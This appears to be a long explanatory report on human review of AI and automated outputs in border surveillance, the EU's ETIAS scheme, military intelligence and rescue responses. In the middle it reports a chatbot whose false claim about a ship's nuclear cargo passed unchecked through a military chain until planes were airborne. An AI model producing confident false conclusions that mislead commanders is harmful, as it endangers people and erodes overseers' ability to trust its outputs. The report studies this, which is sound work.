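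If the Border Patrol required an agent to approve each launch, the five-minute target would put her under a lot of pressure. In the queueing example, one agent with 46 alerts an hour would finish 15 percent of her reviews within five minutes, not counting the time needed to launch. With a second agent, 96 percent of reviews would be finished within five minutes. Automatic launches don't depend on an agent responding in time.

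Launching a drone automatically may be reasonable, because a needless flight is easier to correct than a needless arrest. Live video could also show an agent that the supposed person is a cow before any patrol sets out. But the drone could follow someone based on a label nobody has checked, and its own alert would still need review. Automatic launch postpones the human check, and the agency would still have to staff it.

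ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation scheme, would give officials much longer. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), software would compare each application with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist, and a set of risk indicators. The software wouldn't necessarily use AI. If it found no match, it would issue the authorisation with no human involvement. Each match, called a hit, would go to officials.

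| Step | Who acts | Deadline in the 2018 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the hit really matches the application | ETIAS Central Unit | 12 hours after receiving the file |
| Give an opinion, if its data caused the hit | Another member state or Europol | 60 hours; no reply counts as a positive opinion |
| Issue or refuse the authorisation | National unit of the responsible member state | 96 hours after an admissible application |
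| Decide after asking for more information | National unit | 96 hours after the applicant supplies it |
| Decide after an interview | National unit | 48 hours after the interview |

In 2021, the European Parliament and Council amended this regulation to set the conditions for access to other EU databases (*Regulation (EU) 2021/1152*).

Officials have not yet had to work to these deadlines, because ETIAS is not operating. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reports that the official ETIAS website used to give a start date in the last quarter of 2026 but now describes the system as not in operation. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay in August. Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) reports that in mid-October there was still no launch date and a start in 2026 looked unlikely.

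The Central Unit's 12-hour check is fairly narrow. Its staff would confirm that the data match and delete false hits, and the software would then issue the authorisation if no hits remained. Frontex, the EU border agency that hosts the unit, expects the unit to work around the clock and to identify the risk indicators. Staff who help choose an indicator would therefore check whether a traveller fits it, while the national unit would judge whether the traveller is a risk.

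The national unit may never refuse or approve someone automatically because of a hit on a risk indicator. It must assess each case individually, and the staff member who does so must record the reasons. But some other hits leave it no choice. For example, it must refuse anyone who is the subject of an EU alert refusing entry, so the official can check the match but can't override the refusal. The European Parliament and Council also require it to refuse if another member state it consults gives a negative opinion, but not if Europol does.

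Even with a deadline of several days, an official may have only a minute or two for each case. An official with 480 hits to clear in an eight-hour shift has one minute for each, whether the deadline is 12 hours or 96. The longer deadline helps because staff can leave some of a busy morning's cases until a quieter afternoon. The agency can then staff for roughly its average workload, while an agency with a five-minute target needs enough people for its peaks.

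The difference between the two systems is partly unavoidable. An ETIAS applicant can apply well before travelling, while somebody crossing the border on foot will soon move on. But the five-minute target applies only to launching a drone. An agency could meet it and still give its agents more time to decide whether to send a patrol after the person on the video.

### Too few people to look

The Border Patrol's specialists on the northern border review camera and sensor feeds, but they also answer agents' radio calls and write intelligence reports. GAO found that 88 of their 115 posts (77 percent) were filled at the end of fiscal year 2024. Over the previous five years, the Border Patrol had added 28 camera towers and 1,450 ground sensors along that border. Officials from three sectors said staff shortages at their communications centres reduced their ability to monitor the equipment.

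The gap was widest in the Swanton sector, which had filled only 57 percent of its posts. Its ground sensors had increased from 804 to 1,393, and its apprehensions from 1,563 in fiscal 2019 to 19,773 in fiscal 2024. By GAO's sector figures, the whole northern border had nearly 5,000 ground sensors, about 57 for each specialist employed. Only some of those specialists are on shift at any time.

Most of this equipment does not depend on AI. The northern border had only three Autonomous Surveillance Towers in September 2024. With more of them, people would spend less time watching live feeds but would still have to answer the alerts. Apprehensions have fallen since 2024, which should ease the pressure somewhat, but alerts may have fallen less because animals and vehicles can also set off sensors.

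The vacancies will probably remain unless DHS acts. Officials told GAO that specialists leave because other agencies pay more, and the senior official in charge of workforce planning expected them to leave. DHS has since agreed to act. GAO director MacLeod (2026) told Congress in *Northern Border Security* that CBP was taking steps to hire more specialists and would study a retention bonus. DHS expected to finish this work by January 2027.

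In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said staff shortages had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". "We just don't have the resources anymore", he said, as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

Rojas works in IT security, so his remark is weak evidence about decisions to detain people or refuse them entry. He also said that AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself, should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. They should run without a person only where the department has a strong risk management framework, has analysed its networks and has a protected buffer zone within them, and he wanted continuous monitoring. People would then move from approving actions ("in the loop")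 to supervising the system ("on the loop"), and they would still need enough time to notice a problem and intervene.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to CBP's chief information officer, argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, after which "you are still responsible for the consequences". Assigning responsibility doesn't solve Rojas's problem, because an official responsible for a hundred alerts an hour may still have time to look at only 48.

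### Is a late decision worse than a hurried one?

The argument for less human review starts with the harm caused by delay. Border Patrol officials in one sector told GAO that people who cross illegally can blend into the surrounding community more easily where roads and other infrastructure are good. If an agent there opens an alert half an hour late, it may be useless. The same delay could be fatal for someone who has collapsed in the desert, and some alerts may never get an answer. A hurried human may not be a better judge than the AI, either. In the timed puzzles, people without AI scored 0.51, while the AI scored 0.70.

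Critics of quick approvals reply that a few seconds is too short for a real review, because an official can't open a file, compare two faces carefully or ask a colleague in that time. The agency can still record that a human made the decision, and DHS has used human review to justify lighter safeguards. If the official approves almost everything, the check delays the decision and gives the affected person almost no protection.

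The experiments support this only indirectly, because even the fastest groups averaged about 40 seconds per alien puzzle. In the aircraft study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants had seven or ten seconds and sometimes changed their answers. A few seconds is evidently long enough to react to advice, but it may not be long enough to judge whether the advice is right. The time a reviewer needs depends on the task, and an agency could measure it by testing its own staff under different time limits.

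The two sides are often talking about different parts of the delay. In the 30-minute example, removing the review would save 30 minutes, but adding a second agent would save more than 28 and keep the full 75-second check. Removing the human looks necessary only if the agency can't hire or reassign anyone. Rojas may well be right that his department can't, but a border force spending billions on surveillance equipment would find that harder to argue.

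A short-staffed agency doesn't have to rush every decision equally. It could let a drone take off without approval and keep the longer check for sending armed officers. It could also shorten reviews where a mistake is easy to reverse, but it would need to judge carefully which mistakes those are. Sending a patrol to check an alert set off by a cow wastes an hour or two, while dismissing an alert about a real person takes the case out of the queue, and nobody may look at it again.

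An agency can tell which problem it has by recording when each alert arrives, when an agent opens it and when she decides. Long waits before anyone opens an alert suggest the agency has too few reviewers. If agents decide two seconds after opening most alerts, they probably aren't examining them, and a faster system would only bring them more alerts to approve.

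## What happens when an AI error enters the chain of command?

An agent who gets an alert from a surveillance tower can look at the picture behind it. Many officials who act on AI output see only a report that someone else made from it, and they may not know that AI was involved. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, such a report nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

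### From a question to aircraft in the air

The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command, who had intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, asked an AI chatbot about it. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). It concluded that the ship was carrying components connected to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

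*Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes CNN's account of how commanders prepared to intercept a ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. Two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and a third source said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report and found that an analyst had produced it with AI and that the cargo was misidentified. The military then called off the operation.

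One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is one person's opinion and hard to test. Boarding a Chinese ship by force would have been a serious incident, but the two governments might still have contained it.

The US government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which oversees US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Ornedo's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026) reports that a Defense Department official told the Daily Beast only that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

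Several people could have caught the error earlier. CNN's sources gave the order of events, but what each person could see is partly inference.

| Step | Who could have checked | What they could probably see | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers | The analyst | The question, the answer and some intelligence about the manifest | Which chatbot it was, and whether it cited its sources |
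| AI formats the report | The analyst and any reviewer | The draft, and the original answer if the analyst kept it | Whether anyone else reviewed the report before its release |
| The report circulates | Other analysts and staff officers | A report in the usual format | Whether the report mentioned AI anywhere |
| Commanders plan the interception | Commanders and their intelligence staff | The report, and the underlying intelligence if they asked for it | Who approved the plan and what they asked first |
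| Planes take off and a team prepares to board | Aircrews and the boarding team | Their orders, and perhaps the outside of the ship | How close they came to boarding |
| Officials look again | The officials who found the error | The underlying intelligence | Who they were and what made them look |

The analyst was in the best position to check the chatbot's answer because they could see at least some of the intelligence behind it. Everyone later in the chain of command had less information, although their decisions carried more risk. If nobody had checked again, the first people able to inspect the cargo would have been the armed team sent to board the ship.

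CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The type of product may not matter much, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

Whether an analyst could have caught the mistake depends partly on what kind it was. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up its conclusion. CNN's wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material, also allows for a misread trade name or a confusion between two ships. If the chatbot invented the components, an analyst who compared its answer with the manifest should have noticed, but if it misread the name of a real industrial part, an analyst with no training in nuclear engineering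 might have checked the manifest carefully and still agreed.

### How a claim loses its source

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from, including whether a machine produced it. In this case, readers could have lost track of the claim's provenance at two points. The chatbot merged public and secret material into one conclusion, so a reader would have struggled to tell which material supported the claim about nuclear components. The analyst then put that conclusion into a format that military readers associate with human analysis. Officials apparently learned of the AI's role only when they investigated, so either the report didn't mention AI or nobody noticed that it did.

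The wording of a claim can also become firmer as it moves up. Suppose a chatbot answers that some metal tubes on a manifest "could be used in" a centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. The analyst's draft might describe the tubes as "consistent with" an enrichment programme. A staff officer who has to fit ten reports on one page shortens this to "ship carrying nuclear components", and the order to the aircrew gives only the ship's name and position. Each person has made a reasonable edit, but the word "could" has disappeared. (CNN's sources did not describe the wording of the real report, so it may have been this firm from the start.)

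The format gave the flawed analysis added authority because, Schuler writes, it apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. When analysts had to write every report themselves, a finished report was at least weak evidence that someone had spent hours with the material. A chatbot can produce the same headings and measured tone in seconds, so a polished report is now much weaker evidence of careful work. A commander can allow for automation bias if she knows that a chatbot supplied the main finding, but she can't tell that from a report that looks like all the others.

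Commanders cannot read every intercepted message, so some loss of detail is unavoidable. They are also used to reports whose sources they cannot examine, because secrecy rules restrict who may see signals intelligence. A report with no visible source might therefore raise less suspicion in a military headquarters than in a benefits office.

Distance probably made it harder for the officers planning the interception to ask the analyst questions. CNN sought comment from Special Operations Command Pacific, which suggests but doesn't establish that the analyst worked there. If so, the report concerned a ship in another command's area, and the officers may never have met the analyst.

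In such a chain, each level can reasonably rely on another to check the claim. The commander assumes that the analyst verified the cargo, since that is an analyst's job. The analyst may assume that someone else will check such a serious claim before anybody acts on it. The claim reaches the aircrew unchecked, even though both did their jobs as they understood them.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes a nonbinding consensus on human control of nuclear weapons but warns that AI elsewhere in the system could create "false confidence" in the information leaders receive. It therefore calls on governments to examine the sensors and conventional systems that feed nuclear decisions, as well as the command system. A president with sole control of a launch could still base the decision on a chatbot's mistake.

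### Four approvals, one source

How much protection several human approvals provide depends on what each person checks. Suppose four officials must approve a report, and each checks it against the underlying intelligence and catches half of all false claims. If their mistakes are independent, a false claim gets past all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴).

Now suppose that all four read only the report. One false report in five contains a visible flaw, such as a date that doesn't fit, and each reader has an even chance of spotting it. The other false reports look perfectly sound. The chance that a false report gets past all four is then

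0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.81

| Number of approvals | False reports approved if each official checks the intelligence | False reports approved if all read only the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 85% |
| 4 | 6% | 81% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 80% |

Adding more readers cannot bring the last column below 80 percent, because they can't find a flaw that doesn't show in the text they are given. One official who checks the intelligence does better than eight who don't check it.

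This matters most to the commander, who has to decide how far to trust the approvals. Suppose four in five reports are true and the officials never reject a true one. After four independent checks, only about one in 65 approved reports would be false. If the officials only read the report, about one in six would be false. The commander sees four approvals either way, so she could easily send a boarding party that she would have held back had she known the odds.

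Real reviewers fall somewhere between these two cases. A nuclear engineer who reads only the report may know that the part it names has no use in a weapon, which is evidence that didn't come from the chatbot. Two officials who read the intelligence themselves may still make the same mistake, like the two reviewers who compare the same pair of similar faces.

A report can also seem to have several sources when it has one. The chatbot drew on public information and signals intelligence. Perhaps neither mentioned nuclear components and the claim appeared only when the chatbot combined them, but a reader could still assume that both supported it. Wide circulation could make this worse. If a second analyst had cited the report, or a second chatbot had retrieved it, commanders might have counted the same error twice.

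The news coverage of the episode has the same weakness. Even if dozens of outlets repeated the story, it would be no better confirmed, because they would all be relying on CNN's four sources. Those sources may well be right, and CNN specified which of them described which detail, but independent confirmation would require a document or a witness CNN had not used.

### A late catch

Defenders of the military's process can point out that it worked. Humans were in the loop at every step, someone checked again, and nobody boarded the ship. Even launching the planes may have been a sensible precaution, since a commander can recall an aircraft, and waiting for a complete check could have let the ship reach port if the cargo had been real. It is reasonable to prepare an operation while staff verify the reason for it, as long as they finish before any irreversible step.

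CNN does not report whether anyone had planned this check. The military had a safeguard that worked, though late, if the rules required officials to go back to the raw intelligence before any boarding, but it was lucky if the check happened only because one officer was suspicious. The Maritime Executive adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before. A claim about a Chinese ship and nuclear weapons is likely to attract unusual attention from senior officials, so an error about a small fishing boat might have gone further.

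The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Claims from a single source would still need checking even if analysts stopped using chatbots.

AI still changes the problem by letting one analyst produce more reports, faster, while the number of people who can check them stays the same. One of CNN's sources said AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), a report in China's state-run *Global Times*, Shen Yi of Fudan University makes much the same point about speed taking precedence over verification. Shen wants China and the US to agree on ways to stop a technical failure from becoming a security crisis, which he thinks they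 could do without sharing military models or sensitive data. These are the views of Chinese analysts, not an official response from Beijing.

The US military is expanding its use of AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy for an "AI-first" force that uses AI to support decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The Pentagon's principles require AI to be traceable and people to use appropriate judgment. But Schuler reports, citing CNN, that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output. An analyst could therefore have followed the principles as she understood them and still sent the report.

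Some senior officers have been more cautious than Hegseth. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) names among them Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, where the analyst worked. The article was published in May, around the time of the ship episode or after it, but months before the public heard of the episode, and nothing links the two.

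### When a question can't travel up or across

In the ship episode, a false claim moved up the chain too easily. An Iranian air-defence operator had the opposite problem on January 8, 2020. Hours after Iran fired missiles at US forces in Iraq, the operator's unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, killing all 176 people on board. AI was not part of the official explanation.

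Iran's civil aviation authority reported in 2021 that the unit's crew had moved their missile launcher and failed to realign it, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The operator then fired without the approval that the procedure required. Canada's government did not accept low-level mistakes as a sufficient explanation. Its forensic team held Iran's senior civilian and military authorities responsible, in part because they had left the airspace open to civilian flights.

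A working link might have saved the aircraft, since a superior with a correct radar picture or a list of departures could have recognised it. This would have been an independent check, which the Chinese ship report lacked. Approval from someone who saw only the operator's description of the target would have been much less useful.

Agencies can also fail to tell each other what they are doing. On the night of February 10, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, Texas, on the Mexican border, then lifted it within hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed the closure to a drone incursion by Mexican cartels. News organisations, citing unnamed officials, instead described a dispute over a counter-drone laser. They said the Defense Department had lent the laser to CBP, which used it before the FAA had settled its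 concerns about passenger aircraft.

Neither version involves an AI error. If the second is right, the problem was that CBP and the FAA answer to different departments. A CBP officer could have had every approval her chain of command required, and air traffic controllers still might not have known that someone was about to fire a laser.

### May a supplier limit how a government uses its model?

A government that buys a commercial model also has to deal with a company outside its chain of command. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to remove limits that barred the Defense Department from using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted permission for every lawful use.

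Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets on their own. He also argued that the law had not kept up with AI, because a government can legally buy scattered records about a person and use a model to assemble them into a detailed picture of that person's life. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

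The department replied that it had no interest in either use, that existing law and policy already dealt with them, and that no company could dictate how it makes operational decisions. There is a serious democratic argument for this position. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off a programme's money, but neither the voters nor the troops chose Anthropic's executives. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work during an operation.

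Even if the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor fully autonomous weapons, limits on them could still affect it, because someone has to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance, or whether a weapon is "fully" autonomous when a supervisor can stop it. The supplier gains some power over operations if it makes those decisions, but if the government makes them, the limits protect people only as far as the government interprets them to.

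Commanders can plan around a contractual limit known in advance, and the department can buy from another company if it dislikes the terms. A model that refuses a request halfway through an operation, or a supplier that switches it off, would interfere with command much more directly. The argument about command authority is therefore strong against a supplier that intervenes during operations, but weaker against one that states before the sale what its product is not for.

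Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship, because the analyst was studying a foreign vessel and people decided to intercept it. Public information doesn't show whether the chatbot was Claude or another company's product. Amodei's point about reliability applies to ordinary analysis as well as to autonomous weapons, but a ban on using models for any analysis that might lead to force would be far broader than what Anthropic asked for.

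Hegseth responded to the refusal by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. In early March, Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) described a "challenging transition" away from Claude. One expert it interviewed expected the United States to keep using Claude or another chatbot in its operations.

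Anthropic sued that month. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public position. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a supply chain designation made under a different law. Both rulings were provisional, so neither settled whether the government may punish a supplier for its terms.

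The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that by August the administration had called in executives from the largest AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and told them that the government would review new models. Reviewers would check whether a model could help make biological weapons or break into classified systems, which is separate from the question of how the military may use it.

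## What happens when nobody responds to an alert in time?

An alert about a person in danger is useful only if somebody reaches that person in time. People die on the US-Mexico border from heat, cold and thirst, many near surveillance towers. In September 2026, *MIT Technology Review* and *Times of San Diego* published what they described as the first comprehensive map of deaths near the towers, after a 15-month investigation called "Dying on Camera".

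### How the journalists matched deaths to towers

*Media Monitor* (2026), a series of news summaries from Newsroom America, describes how the journalists had to build their own list of deaths from many sets of records. They took more than 1,700 Arizona cases from the group Humane Borders and nearly 1,000 cases from No More Deaths, whose data covered California, New Mexico and parts of Arizona and Texas. Texas was the largest gap because it leaves death investigations to its counties and does not share the records online. The journalists asked sheriffs in 17 Texas counties for records, and 14 sent usable ones. Some counties charged between $300 and $1,300. After leaving out cases whose location was too vague, the journalists had nearly 4,000 places where somebody had found human remains.

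Starting from EFF's map, they compared these places with the locations of nearly 600 towers. A tower could have detected someone only if it was already standing, so they spent months checking satellite images to see when hundreds of towers first appeared. They also estimated when each person died. Greg Hess, who directs the medical examiner's office in Pima County, Arizona, advised them on how to turn descriptions of a scene and a body into a rough date. Finally, they studied the terrain to see whether a hill might have blocked a tower's view.

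*Media Monitor* reports that more than 1,050 people died within a tower's advertised range between 2015 and early 2026, roughly a quarter of the deaths examined. More than 110 of them died within range of the autonomous towers that Anduril has built since 2021. The rest died near towers from several manufacturers, including Elbit Systems and General Dynamics.

Nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one death within range. The journalists, quoted in Matias (2026), write that the deaths "are not failures of a few towers", and the wide spread is evidence against blaming a few badly placed ones. But CBP presumably puts towers where many people cross, so most towers would likely have some deaths nearby even if they worked fairly well.

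### Two people who died near towers

According to O'Donnell and Guo, José Morales Bernal walked into southern New Mexico on the morning of April 8, 2024, within range of three new Anduril towers. They write that his crossing "should have triggered a chain of technological alerts and human responses". *Media Monitor* reports that landfill workers spotted him before the Border Patrol did. His body lay 360 feet from the nearest tower, and an autopsy concluded that he had died of environmental exposure.

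A distance of 360 feet can't explain why nobody reached him. Either all three towers failed to detect him, or agents received an alert and did not answer it or could not find him. A building or a dip in the ground may have hidden him from one tower, but is less likely to have hidden him from all three. CBP doesn't publish its alerts, so there may have been one about him even though none is public.

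The second case comes from the Otay Mountain Wilderness, outside San Diego. *She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) tells the story of Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman who crossed on September 14, 2025. She sent voice messages to her mother and sister as she walked, and that afternoon she told them she could not go on. Her remains lay there for about two weeks before anyone collected them. According to *Media Monitor*, a General Dynamics tower with a view of the place stood a mile away, and a newer Anduril tower was 1.4 miles away behind a hill. The Border Patrol did not answer questions about whether the tower with the view was working.

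Perlmutter, quoted in *She Died at the San Diego Border* (Fitzgerald, 2026), sees two possibilities in such cases. Either the system did not detect people in distress, or it did and officials did not respond. But a patrol might also have gone out and failed to find the person, or a tower might have detected her hours earlier, when she was still walking and seemed to be in no trouble.

The towers' radar looks for movement, so it will probably detect a person who is walking more easily than one who has collapsed. The known labels include "person" but not "person in distress". The best chance to detect someone may therefore come hours before the emergency, when the alert looks like an alert for any other crossing. A station with several such alerts and one patrol has no obvious reason to send the patrol to that person first.

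### What a clear line of sight adds

*Times of San Diego* counted at least 138 cases since 2022 in which someone found a migrant's remains within the nominal range of a tower in California. Steep slopes, such as those on Otay Mountain, can block a camera's view of places within range, so *MIT Technology Review* analysed the terrain separately. It estimated that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of the places where remains were found.

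More than half of the 138 cases means at least 70, which is still a lot for one part of the border, but hills may have blocked the view in up to 68 others. In mountains, a count based on range alone may therefore include many people whom no tower could have seen. The journalists found that most deaths along the whole border did not occur in the towers' blind spots. If so, excluding the deaths in blind spots would still leave at least about 525 of the 1,050.

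A clear line of sight from a tower to a place rules out terrain as an innocent explanation, but leaves several others. The camera may have been pointing elsewhere, or, if the tower was an older one, nobody may have been watching the feed.

### Where the response can fail

Current and former agents and officials described several kinds of failure to the journalists. They occur at different stages and need different remedies.

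| Failure | Main evidence | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment is broken | About 150 of 500 tower cameras were out of service in 2024 | Which towers were working when each person died |
| The tower doesn't detect the person | Agents describe crossings that towers failed to capture | How often this happens |
| The software applies the wrong label | Agents describe groups of people labelled as cattle | The error rate in the field |
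| An alert gets no response | Agents describe having too few people to respond | How many alerts nobody answered |
| Nobody investigates the death | CBP has no process for checking deaths against tower records | What the towers recorded |

**Broken equipment.** The figure for cameras comes from an internal memo that NBC News obtained in October 2024, and it covers older towers, not autonomous ones. TechRadar's *US border surveillance towers face significant operational failures* explains part of the delay in repairs. The Border Patrol uses the towers, but the FAA is responsible for maintaining them, so a Border Patrol chief probably has to request repairs rather than order them. CBP began its current expansion more than a year after the memo, and the share of broken cameras may have changed.

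A working tower can miss someone because of terrain, weather or vegetation, or because its sensors are pointing elsewhere. Anduril did not answer questions about how its towers perform in mountains. This failure is the hardest for the agency to measure because it has no sensor record of the crossing. Footprints, an arrest further inland or a body may later show that a tower missed someone.

If the software labels a group of people as cattle, it sends no alert, so agents can't catch the mistake by reviewing alerts. People who walk bent over or close together at night may well look like livestock on a thermal camera. The journalists' account relies on what agents told them, so it shows that the error happens but not how often.

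More detection can't fix a failure to respond to alerts. Agents said they were stretched too thin to respond to alerts. Some alerts go unanswered because queues are long, and some responses are late because of distance. In August 2026 CBP told GAO that it had nothing to add about its plans to hire more specialists to watch surveillance feeds on the northern border. Priorities may also matter. Bryce Peterson of No More Deaths told the journalists that people who need rescue "are not a priority". That is a critic's judgment, and testing it would require comparing how quickly agents respond to people in distress with how quickly they respond to other crossings.

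CBP is not required to check whether its towers should have detected a person who died, and it has no process for doing so. *Media Monitor* reports that sources told the journalists CBP had never audited the deaths near its towers, although it has been able to since at least 2015. CBP typically deletes footage after 30 days unless somebody opens an internal review.

The 30-day limit is a serious problem because many bodies lie undiscovered for longer. In the case of Gómez Hernández, the agency would have had about two weeks left to save the footage after her remains were collected. If a hiker finds a body after six weeks, the footage will normally be gone. Keeping all footage for years would be expensive and would mean storing many images of people who live near the border. A log of alerts and tower faults would take up far less space and could settle many of these cases.

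The agency therefore has little chance to learn from a death. If the software mistook the person for a cow, engineers could use the pictures to improve it, but only if someone connects the body to the recording in time. In October 2025, DHS also dissolved its department-level office for overseeing major spending programmes, which removed one place where officials might have asked whether the towers were working.

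### Within range is not the same as seen

Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower missed a detection. Both points are correct, since a supplier can't send a patrol and the tower may have detected a person who then got no help. But if a person dies after an alert goes unanswered, the system as a whole has still failed, in the response rather than the detection.

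CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, Hilton Beckham, described what the autonomous towers do and said the agency judges the technology by detection, the coordination of responses, agents' safety and mission outcomes. "Mission outcomes" could include lives saved, but none of this explains what happened near the people who died. The journalists say neither CBP nor Anduril substantively addressed their questions. General Dynamics referred them to CBP, and Elbit did not reply.

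The journalists acknowledge several weaknesses in their count. Their dates for when towers appeared and when people died are approximate. If a satellite image from March shows no tower and one from June shows a tower, someone who died in April could have died before or after it went up. These errors could make the total too high or too low. The map also leaves out roughly a quarter of CBP's 800 or so towers, so the total misses any deaths near them.

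The most basic limit of the count is that it doesn't show how many people would have died without towers, or how the risk near towers compares with the risk elsewhere.

| Route | Crossings in a year | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley with towers | 50,000 | 10 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Remote canyon without towers | 5,000 | 5 | 1 in 1,000 |

Ten of these deaths, or two-thirds, happened within range of a tower, but the valley where the towers stand was five times as safe per crossing. The towers may have helped, and if the risk there would otherwise have been 1 in 2,500, they saved ten lives. The valley may also have been safer simply because it has a road and water, and the ten deaths are consistent with either explanation.

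Counting only deaths within range can also miss harm the towers cause. If 2,000 of the people in the canyon went there just to avoid the towers, about two of them would die at the canyon's level of risk, and neither death would be counted. Research on where remains were found suggests this happens. The Conversation's *Crossing the US-Mexico border is deadlier than ever for migrants* reports that surveillance towers have pushed people onto more remote and lethal routes outside the detection zones.

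In a 2020 report, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found a similar problem in measuring the towers' benefits, because the outcomes that would indicate success "are not directly observable". RAND judged that the towers probably did more to deter crossings than to improve what agents know. A person who decides not to cross leaves no record, and neither does one who takes a longer route and survives. Estimating the towers' overall effect would require figures for crossings and deaths on nearby and alternative routes, before and after each tower went up.

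Even without that comparison, the investigation gives CBP good reason to examine individual cases. More than 1,050 deaths occurred near equipment meant to find people, and CBP has records that the journalists lack.

### Rescues and what the records leave out

The Border Patrol responded to 3,302 rescue events in fiscal year 2024 and rescued 5,679 people, according to GAO. Type Investigations' *911 on the border* (2024) found that the agency picks up thousands of migrants alive after they call for help, although its pursuit of migrants can put them in danger.

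Some of these rescues may well have begun with a tower. CBP press releases have described cases in which a camera operator spotted someone in trouble and sent agents, which is evidence that the towers can save lives. But CBP chooses which cases to publicise, and GAO gives no figure for rescues that followed a tower alert, so the 5,679 people can't serve as an estimate of lives the towers saved.

The figures are also hard to compare over time. GAO's *Border Security* (2025) reports 704 recorded deaths and more than 5,800 rescue events in fiscal year 2023. Rescue events fell to 3,302 the next year. Fewer people may have needed help, but the Border Patrol also issued new procedures in March 2024 that defined a rescue for its reports to Congress, so a change in counting could explain part of the fall.

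GAO's July 2026 report deals mainly with rescue beacons, which people in remote areas can activate to call for help. The Border Patrol linked 70 rescues to them in fiscal year 2024, or about 2 percent of its rescue events. A beacon has an advantage over a tower because the person who activates it has decided they need rescue, so agents don't have to rely on software to detect distress. But the person has to be able to reach the beacon and accept that the agents who come may also arrest them.

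A federal law on missing persons and unidentified remains requires CBP to report to Congress on these beacons each year. GAO found that the 2025 report left out the number of beacons in each sector, how often people in distress activated each beacon, and what kind of distress they were in. Officials said they had omitted the sector counts by mistake. CBP had never reported the activations or types of distress, and officials said they had not known that the law required this information.

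GAO recommended that the Border Patrol write the legal requirements into its procedures, so that meeting them doesn't depend on one manager's memory. DHS agreed and set a target date of October 30, 2026, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open when it described that plan. Border Patrol officials said the 2026 report would include the missing information.

The Border Patrol's records of deaths have improved somewhat. The law requires the agency to document remains on the border no matter who finds them, but in 2022 GAO found that it had not recorded all the deaths it should have (The Intercept, 2022). GAO now says the agency has carried out GAO's 2022 advice by revising its guidance and coordinating with outside bodies. No More Deaths' *US-Mexico Border Death Database*, updated in October 2026, still describes two of the agency's datasets as "very flawed". Both assessments can be right,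 because the database goes back to 1998 and better guidance doesn't restore records missing from earlier years.

In March 2026 the Border Patrol moved its records of deaths and rescues to a new application inside a tool that agents already use to log tracking efforts and sensor activations. This might eventually make it easier to check whether a sensor went off near a person who died, but GAO doesn't mention any plan to use the application that way. GAO also says it is too early to know how the change will affect the reports to Congress.

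Three sectors also use a separate application with a live map of rescue beacons and unresolved 911 calls, which is close to what a supervisor would need to notice that a call for help has gone unanswered. The agency is testing an updated version in a fourth sector and plans to extend it to the others.

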